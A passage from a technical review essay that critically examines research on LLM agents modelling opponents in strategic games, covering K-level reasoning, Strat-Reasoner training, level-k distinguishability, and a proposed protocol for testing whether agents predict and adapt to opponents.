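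Low exploitability isn't enough for good results either. When prompted directly, Llama spread its Blotto moves almost evenly over all 45 possible allocations. This made it hard to exploit, but it often chose bad allocations, and FPIRLM and PSROLM both earned more. In the auction, PSROLM had by far the lowest exploitability of the three algorithms, but it only tied with the direct prompt and didn't beat chain of thought.

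The results for the 11–20 game look doubtful. In this game, players receive the number they choose, plus 20 if it is exactly one below the opponent's. The paper reports that all three algorithms settled within two rounds on strategies with an exploitability of 0. But the best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on, so repeated best responses should cycle here too. To reach 0, players would have to randomize over numbers with precise probabilities.

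The experiments also don't show how much the language model contributes. Because there are only 45 moves, a program can calculate the best response exactly, and the researchers include no version that replaces the model's suggestions with random candidates. They prove that a simplified PSROLM eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium, but the proof would also hold for a random number generator, because it requires only that every move have some chance of being proposed.

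### Training a model to predict its opponent's reasoning

*Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small, 4-billion-parameter model, on two-player games. On every turn, the model reasons freely and then fills in four fields: what the opponent intended by its last move, what the opponent expects the model to do now, what the model itself intends, and what the model predicts the opponent will do next.

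Both players fill in the same form, so the training program can compare one player's beliefs with what the other wrote or did:

- the guess at the opponent's intent with the intent that the opponent stated
- the guess at the opponent's expectation with the prediction that the opponent wrote down
- the prediction of the opponent's next move with the move that followed

An untrained copy of Qwen3-4B rates each match from 0 to 1, and the average is the turn's reasoning score, S. The program generates two alternative answers for each turn and standardises their scores. It then combines the result with the usual signal from the game's outcome:

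A = A(return) + 0.2 × (S − mean) / standard deviation

An answer becomes more likely in future if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The second term rewards good reasoning even in games the model loses.

Standardising the scores of only two answers discards the size of the difference between them. The higher score always becomes the same positive number and the lower one its negative, whether the scores were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.85. Small errors by the judge can therefore have as much effect as real differences in quality. The third comparison is also flawed, because an alternative answer may contain a different move from the one played, but the program still checks that answer's prediction against the opponent's reply to the move that was played. A correct forecast of the reply to the other move can count as wrong.

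He and colleagues trained separate versions of the model for each game and each side, then tested them on the same games and on harder, related ones. The opponents were search programs in the board games and equilibrium strategies in poker. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the two players share a score. The table gives normalised scores, averaged over turn orders and opponent strengths. MARSHAL is another 4-billion-parameter model, trained by playing games against itself.

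| Game | Qwen3-4B | MARSHAL | Strat-Reasoner | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (trained) | 67.6 | 78.1 | 80.8 | 86.9 |
| Kuhn poker (trained) | 70.4 | 74.5 | 92.3 | 82.1 |
| Mini Hanabi (trained) | 58.5 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 86.0 |
| Connect Four (new) | 60.3 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 91.7 |
| Leduc Hold'em (new) | 58.8 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Simple Hanabi (new) | 55.5 | 65.7 | 68.6 | 72.8 |

Strat-Reasoner improved on its base model in every game, including those it had not trained on. The paper's headline gain of 22.1% is the average relative improvement over the base model across all test settings. The gain over MARSHAL was much smaller everywhere except Kuhn poker. MARSHAL scored higher, 81 to 73, when moving second against the stronger tic-tac-toe program. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose reasoning model, beat Strat-Reasoner in five of the six games, and its lead was largest in two of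 the games Strat-Reasoner had not trained on.

He and colleagues did not run K-R or any other prompting scaffold, so it is unclear whether training beats simulating the opponent during play. In Mini Hanabi, a model that filled in the recursive form but trained only on game results, without the reasoning reward, did not rise above the baseline. Writing down beliefs about the opponent evidently wasn't enough for a model this small. Raising the weight of the reward for accurate beliefs from 0.2 to 0.3 cut the final Mini Hanabi score from 2.37 to 1.81 out of 4.

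The test opponents are also poorly suited to measuring opponent modelling. The poker opponents, like the CFR+ program that Suspicion-Agent faced, have no exploitable patterns, and predicting a search program largely means finding good moves on the board. During training, the opponent was another version of the same small model, so accurate beliefs about its reasoning may not apply to a different kind of opponent.

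Xie and colleagues tested trained models against an unfamiliar language model, and the gains carried over poorly. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on examples of good moves in hide-and-seek. Against an opponent from the training set, the model's score rose from −13.5 to +2.3 per match as seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as hider. Against GPT-5.4, it scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider. A separate model trained by reinforcement learning scored more than 33 points in each role against the opponent that repeats winning moves, but lost to GPT-5.4 in both.

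*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another training method and reports higher rewards in a cooperative conversation game when one player was trained with it.

Training has a practical advantage over K-R, since the finished model needs only one call per move. But it requires access to the model's weights, and He and colleagues needed about 100 hours on two data-centre GPUs for their most complex game. Developers who can reach a frontier model only through its public interface are usually limited to prompts and scaffolds, and controlled tests of these methods on frontier models are missing.

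## Testing whether the agent models its opponent

A higher score doesn't show that a scaffold has made an agent model its opponent. An agent models its opponent only if it predicts what that particular opponent will do, bases its moves on those predictions, and changes both when the opponent changes. It can win without doing any of this. For example, an agent that always chooses low numbers will win a guessing game in which the other four players choose high ones.

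### How close the predictions were

In Zhang and colleagues' measurements of the guessing game, K-R's predictions were more accurate than PCoT's from the first round and improved as the game went on. This is the most direct evidence in K-R's favour. The wording of K-R's final question can't explain this result, because the program collects the predictions before asking that question.

But almost any predictor's error shrinks as the numbers fall. If the average starts at 50 and falls by 20% every round, someone who expects each average to equal the last one is off by 10 in round 2 and by only 1.7 in round 10. K-R also opened with lower numbers than PCoT, which pulls the average down and makes absolute errors smaller. Measuring errors as percentages would remove that advantage. A fair test would also require K-R to beat a simple forecasting rule, such as expecting everyone to choose the previous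 target.

### When the simulator is nearly a copy of the opponent

In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated other copies of GPT-4, so accurate predictions there don't show that it can predict other opponents. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 play against four GPT-4 opponents. Each cell in the table below gives the player's result with a direct prompt, then with K-R. The guessing columns show the share of rounds won, and the auction columns show days survived.

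| Method of the four GPT-4 opponents | Guessing, GPT-3.5 | Guessing, GPT-4 | Auction, GPT-3.5 | Auction, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.43 → 0.82 | 5.0 → 9.4 | 5.9 → 9.4 |
| Chain of thought | 0.14 → 0.37 | 0.07 → 0.63 | 5.3 → 8.1 | 5.7 → 10.0 |
| Persona prompting | 0.10 → 0.23 | 0.05 → 0.46 | 5.0 → 7.5 | 5.7 → 9.3 |
| Reflexion | 0.24 → 0.38 | 0.42 → 0.78 | 5.0 → 8.5 | 9.4 → 10.0 |
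| Self-Refine | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.10 → 0.46 | 5.1 → 6.7 | 6.3 → 7.9 |
| PCoT | 0.19 → 0.46 | 0.03 → 0.85 | 4.1 → 6.8 | 8.5 → 9.7 |
| Average | 0.16 → 0.29 | 0.18 → 0.67 | 4.9 → 7.8 | 6.9 → 9.4 |

In the guessing game, K-R added 0.13 to GPT-3.5's average win rate and 0.48 to GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 gained nothing against opponents that answered a direct prompt, even though these should have been the easiest to simulate, since K-R at K=2 simulates direct answers. These results are roughly consistent with much of GPT-4's gain coming from simulating itself.

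But GPT-3.5 also made the final choice, and it may have mishandled good predictions. The paper doesn't report how accurate its predictions were. A researcher could find out which step failed by using one model to predict and another to choose. If GPT-4 chooses well with its own predictions and badly with GPT-3.5's, the weakness is in the simulation. If GPT-3.5 chooses badly even with GPT-4's predictions, the weakness is in the final choice.

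The auction results count against the copying explanation. With K-R, GPT-3.5 survived 9.4 days against direct-prompt opponents, up from 5.0 and as long as GPT-4 survived with K-R. In this game, the simulator evidently doesn't have to be a copy of the opponent, and it may not have to be accurate either. The score counts days survived and ignores leftover money, so any prediction that makes a cautious bidder bid more is likely to help. Giving the player predictions from an unrelated auction would show how much of the gain comes from higher bids alone.

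### Opponents that follow a script

Scripted opponents are a cleaner test because no language model is a copy of them. Zhang and colleagues tested three models against six scripts in the guessing game. Each cell again gives the share of rounds won with a direct prompt, then with K-R.

| What the four scripted opponents choose | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40 | 0.30 → 0.43 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 0.65 → 0.97 |
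| Numbers scattered around 40 | 0.13 → 0.22 | 0.11 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.77 |
| Steadily falling numbers, all four alike | 0.12 → 0.12 | 0.17 → 0.32 | 0.05 → 0.48 |
| Steadily falling numbers, each at its own rate | 0.17 → 0.13 | 0.19 → 0.42 | 0.34 → 0.74 |
| The previous target | 0.04 → 0.11 | 0.22 → 0.38 | 0.01 → 0.75 |
| Numbers scattered around the previous target | 0.03 → 0.08 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.18 |
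| Average | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.18 → 0.35 | 0.26 → 0.65 |

GPT-4's average rose by 0.39, so K-R's gains can't all come from copying. But the direct prompt is again a weak baseline. Self-Refine, which doesn't simulate opponents, averaged 0.46 with GPT-4 and won 99% of rounds against the players who always chose 40, slightly more than K-R. K-R's gains were larger for stronger models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that stronger models are better both at simulating opponents and at reasoning about the result, but we can't separate the two effects using these scores.

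Beating players who repeat the previous target demands very little, so K-R's success against them is weak evidence that it can read a rule from a history, though it looks like the best evidence K-R has. If all four opponents choose the last target, T, the fifth player wins with any number between about 0.41T and T. A one-line program that always chose 0.8 times the last target would have won every round.

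The variation in the opponents' numbers around that target doesn't by itself explain K-R's drop to 0.18. By a rough calculation, the one-line program would still win at least half the rounds, because in the early rounds its choice is below nearly every number the script produces. K-R's simulations therefore seem to have stopped following the pattern once the opponents' numbers no longer matched the targets exactly. This is a serious limitation, since people and language models rarely follow a rule perfectly.

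### A change in play that needs no prediction

In the Prisoner's Dilemma tests by Zhang and colleagues, defection replaced cooperation as K rose, and both players defected in nine of ten games at K=4. The researchers present this as a better approximation of the Nash equilibrium, but it isn't evidence of opponent modelling, since defecting scores higher than cooperating whatever the other player does. The extra calls may have given the model more chances to find the better move, or made the situation look more like a contest.

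In the full results, the K=2 player defected in 3 of 10 games against a K=1 player, 8 of 10 against a K=3 player and 9 of 10 against a K=4 player. It couldn't see its opponent's K, so these rates should have been about equal if each game was played separately. A gap as large as the one between 3 and 9 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. Perhaps the ten games formed a series in which the players saw each other's earlier moves, and the K=2 player retaliated. That would be a response to a particular opponent, but the player could produce it just by copying its opponent's last move.

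### Games that keep the levels apart

To measure how many steps ahead an agent reasons, a researcher needs a game in which each depth leads to a different move. Zhang and Sarkar call this level-k distinguishability. A game has it up to depth K if

a(k₁) ≠ a(k₂) whenever 0 ≤ k₁ < k₂ ≤ K.

Their proof that K-R's negotiation game fails this condition covers the simplified one-shot version, in which levels 0 and 2 play identically. If q is the pool of items, s is the level-0 claim and both players value every item, the claims are:

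a(0) = s  
a(1) = q − s  
a(2) = q − (q − s) = s

This holds for every starting claim and all positive values, so changing the starting claim or the payoffs wouldn't help. The proof doesn't cover the game K-R played, in which the two sides take turns making offers. It concerns only whether an observer can infer a depth from a claim, not K-R's win rate.

In any game with a limited number of possible moves, a move must repeat at some level. In the 0.8 game, with choices rounded to whole numbers, every level up to 12 has a different choice, but levels 12 and 13 both round to 3.

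In the ring game that Zhang and Sarkar built, repeating the same step stops working at level 4. The level-3 request is 11, so a level-4 player expects both neighbours to request 11 and compares three options:

- A request of 8 is 3 below the left neighbour's and pays 8 + 10 = 18.
- A request of 18 is 7 above the right neighbour's and pays 18 + 3 = 21.
- A request of 20 earns no bonus and pays 20.

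The best response is therefore 18. The same jump occurs whenever subtracting 3 would give a number below 11. The sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, and then 20 again. Levels 0 to 9 all have different moves, but level 10 has the same move as level 0, so the researchers left out the trials in which level 10 was the right answer.

Even in a game where each level gives a different answer, the measured depth depends on the anchor, the number from which steps are counted. In a guessing game with a multiplier of 2/3, the largest model tested in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, answered 44.44 at every temperature setting. That is a depth of only 0.3 counted from the usual anchor of 50, but exactly two steps counted from 100.

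### Told the level, or left to infer it

Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three known games so that different levels of reasoning lead to different choices. In the money request game, two players each ask for 50 to 70 points. Each gets the amount requested, plus a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player or 8 for exactly 1 less. In the all-pay auction, two players bid 0 to 10, both pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins 12. In the demand game, two players claim shares of 20. If the claims total 20 or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise, the player who claimed less gets 80% of their own claim and the other gets nothing.

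The four models in the study either read a description of the opponent's level or could look up 30 of its past moves. The table gives the range across the models. Its last column, calculated from the paper's sampling rule, gives the share of a level-1 opponent's past moves that are the level-1 move.

| Game | Told: exactly right | Told: within one level | Inferred: exactly right | Inferred: within one level | Past moves at the intended level |
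|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money request | 49–91% | 96–100% | 81–91% | 81–91% | 96% |
| Ring | 41–87% | 81–98% | 55–66% | 56–71% | 84% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 96–100% | 10–18% | 78–90% | 67% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 89–94% | 1–3% | 1–6% | 41% |

Every model came within one level in more than 80% of trials in every game when it was told its opponent's level. When the models had to infer the level, exact accuracy was high in the money request game but close to zero in the demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy falls sharply when models must infer an opponent's level from its play, and that the size of the drop varies across games.

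The scoring may account for much of this. The program drew the past moves at random, giving more weight to moves with higher payoffs for the opponent. It then counted only the best response to the opponent's most likely move as correct. A player who faces a spread of moves should choose the best response to the whole spread, which can be a different move.

The all-pay auction shows the effect. A level-1 opponent bids 1 about 67% of the time, 2 about 22% of the time, and sometimes more. The answer scored as correct is 2, which earns 7.4 on average, but a bid of 3 earns 8.1. A model that worked this out and bid 3 would be scored as one level off, which is consistent with the large gap between exact and within-one accuracy in this game. In the demand game, the opponent's moves are so spread out that the demand scored as correct, 18, earns only 5.9 on average, while a demand of 15 earns 10.5.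 The games rank in the same order by inferred score as by the last column of the table.

Two errors that Zhang and Sarkar describe may be reasonable responses to how the opponent actually plays. Against a level-9 opponent in the money request game, the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials instead of 50, the answer scored as correct. The paper treats this as falling back to the level-0 move. But about 76% of such an opponent's moves are 52, so asking for 50 earns 50 + 0.76 × 24, or about 68 on average, while asking for 70 guarantees 70. The paper also reports that models reasoned several levels too far against a level-0 opponent whose past moves were random. In the auction, the best bid against random bids is 10, which is scored as nine levels too deep.

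Some of the low scores may still be real failures. We can't tell from the paper, which doesn't list the models' moves in the demand game, but the researchers have released their logs. Others could use these to score each move by how much it would earn on average against the moves the opponent actually played. This would measure opponent modelling better than agreement with a level does.

A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, marked whether the reasoning described the opponent as thinking about the tested model's choice. When the tested models had to infer the opponent's level, they were more accurate in trials where their reasoning did this.

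| Model | Trials with explicit talk of the opponent's beliefs | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 40% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 28% | 30% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 21% | 16% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 66% | 21% | 10% |

This is only a correlation, since Zhang and Sarkar did not vary whether the models were prompted to reason this way. The models may have done so more often in the games or at the levels where the scored answer was easier to reach. Zhang and Sarkar also say that better-performing models talk about the opponent's beliefs more often, but their results don't support this. Sonnet talked about those beliefs least and had the highest overall accuracy, about 21%, compared with 17 to 18% for the other three models.

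### Whether moves follow beliefs

To act on an opponent model, an agent has to form a belief about the opponent and then choose a good response to it. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, tested the two steps separately. To test the second, they told eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, how deeply the opponent reasoned, and checked whether each model chose the best response. Most could, even when the opponent reasoned fairly deeply, including in a game invented for the study, with six lettered moves per player and no story, so the models couldn't have remembered the answer. In the guessing game, many of the errors were arithmetic, and accepting answers within 10% of the exact number instead of 5% often raised the scores noticeably.

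The researchers then let the models form their own beliefs in the guessing game and varied only the description of the opponent. o3 played at level 2 against a human and played the equilibrium against a language model, an expert or itself. DeepSeek-R1 played at level 2 against a human, at level 3 against a language model and at the equilibrium against an expert or itself. These are sensible guesses about types of player, but the models based them on the label alone, since they had seen none of the opponent's play. Calling a simulated opponent an expert in a scaffold may therefore change the prediction even when the history of play is the same.

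Forming an accurate belief from evidence seems harder than using one. In the hide-and-seek experiments by Xie and colleagues, models predicted better when they were given the opponent's type and settings than when they had to infer these from the history. Training on examples that also left out the settings narrowed the gap, though not equally for all opponents.

Accurate beliefs don't guarantee consistent moves either. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares each model's actions in two small poker games and a board game with the best response to the belief it had stated. The models did not follow their beliefs more often when those beliefs were closer to the ones equilibrium play implies. The comparison also includes the agreement expected by chance, which matters in games with few moves. With two options, one of them best, a random choice agrees with the belief half the time.

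Zhang and Sarkar found much closer agreement when they told models the opponent's level. The depth implied by a model's stated belief then nearly always matched the depth implied by its move. They regard this as an upper estimate, because they could compare the two only when each matched a single level, and confused reasoning often matched none. Their task also required one calculation from a known starting point, whereas a poker player has to weigh several possible hands.

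### Whether the agent adapts

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* makes the strongest claim that models don't adapt during a game. The Qwen 2.5 models' contributions to a shared pot rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, while people's fell by 0.91.

The same models can respond to others. When told what the other players contributed on average and asked for a contribution in return, the 32-billion-parameter model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others. The range for people who match others' contributions is 0.5 to 0.7. Smaller models responded less.

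The contributions may therefore have held steady because the other players in each group were agents of the same kind, whose contributions were steady too. An agent that matches what others give would have had little to react to. Better evidence for a fixed level comes from games in which the prompt announced the final round. A player who looks ahead has a reason to keep the money in that round, but the largest model went on contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature setting. But the study covers only one family of older models, and according to the study, other researchers have seen frontier models defect in the last round. Testing whether an agent adapts requires an opponent whose behavior changes.

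### Games that models already know

The guessing game and the Prisoner's Dilemma appear in many textbooks, so a model may remember a good move instead of working it out. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on random payoff tables without names or stories. The model had solved named textbook games perfectly. On the anonymous tables, it came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two moves per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even counting the best of four attempts. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered the two-move rate from 34% to 10%.

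A simple rule that picks the move with the best worst-case outcome succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28% of the same games, so the small tables weren't especially hard. Training the model on solved games with two and three moves raised its success on five-move games to 61%, which suggests that it could learn the calculation but hadn't done so before.

Zhang and Sarkar cite a related result by Georgousis and colleagues (2026), who changed the payoffs of familiar games and found that models kept playing the well-known strategy after the equilibrium had changed.

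These findings don't carry over directly to opponent modelling. Finding an equilibrium for both players is harder than replying to one predicted move, which larger models managed in Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli's made-up game. Memory could explain why a model plays well with no scaffold, or why it makes a good first move that looks like a prediction. It can't easily explain K-R's lead over chain of thought, because both methods used the same GPT-4 with the same knowledge of the guessing game.

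### A test protocol

The following tests distinguish between the explanations. They work best with scripted opponents, because a program can then compute the correct prediction and the best response in every round.

| Change | Result if the agent models its opponent | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Give the simulator another opponent's history | The predictions move towards that opponent's behaviour | Unchanged predictions come from a general idea of how people play, or from the model's own habits |
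| Replace the opponent halfway through the game | The predictions change within a few rounds, and the moves change with them | If only the predictions change, the final call is ignoring them. If neither changes, the agent isn't learning from the history |
| Put false predictions into the final call | The move becomes the best response to the false predictions, and the score falls | If the move and the score stay the same, the gain comes from the extra calls or the wording |
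| Change the payoffs so that the familiar move is wrong | The move follows the new payoffs | A model that still makes the familiar move is remembering the game |
| Run the simulation on a different model from the opponent's | The predictions stay accurate | If they get much worse, the simulator was right because it was a copy |

An agent could pass the tests that give it false predictions and new payoffs but fail the test that swaps in another opponent's history. It would act well on predictions but predict the same behaviour from everyone. That may be enough for a single meeting with a stranger, but the agent would gain nothing from a long history with an opponent.

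In the five-player guessing game, exchanging the histories of Bob and Cindy at the same table doesn't work, because their predictions swap too and the average stays the same. The researcher has to take the replacement history from another table or use a two-player game. The prediction part of this test needs no new games, because a program can rerun the simulation calls on histories from old ones.

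If the opponent changes its rule midway, an agent shouldn't be able to predict the new rule's moves by repeating the opponent's last one. In rock-paper-scissors, a script could play rock, paper and scissors in order for 20 rounds and then reverse the order. The researcher should also run games without a change, to see how much the predictions drift in those. The length of the visible history matters too. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), the prompt shows a model only the latest ten rounds of a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma. With a window like that, the moves made under the old rule are gone from the prompt ten rounds after the change, whereas a full history would keep them there to the end.

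If an agent fails to adjust, the researcher can test whether it recognised the new rule. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) asks models to identify the hidden strategies behind a record of rock-paper-scissors, estimate the probability of each move, and continue the game in the same way. These tasks can distinguish a model that never finds the rule from one that names it correctly but continues the game wrongly.

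False predictions need to call for clearly different moves. In the water auction, a highest opposing bid of $30 calls for a bid of $31, and one of $60 calls for $61. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor choice because defecting is the best response to either prediction. The final call should also leave out the opponents' history. If the history is included, the model may reject a false prediction because the history contradicts it, which would be good judgement and not a sign that it ignores predictions.

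*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) has a useful design for testing models on unfamiliar payoffs. It uses four versions of each game: the original, one with a new story and new labels, one that also changes the numbers, and one with payoffs that make the well-known behaviour unprofitable. In the last version of the 11–20 game, the bonus goes to a player who exceeds the other's number instead of undercutting it, so a model that still undercuts is repeating the familiar strategy. The study also tests, outside the game, whether each model can name the game from its instructions.

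New labels can introduce their own biases, since a model may prefer certain words or numbers. For this reason, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* replaced both the usual names of the options in rock-paper-scissors and the numbers 1 to 3. Each language model then played 40 rounds against a program that reasoned at a set level. The human participants faced all three levels, but each model faced only one. To show whether a model's play changes with its opponent, the study would need to test each model against at least one more opponent.
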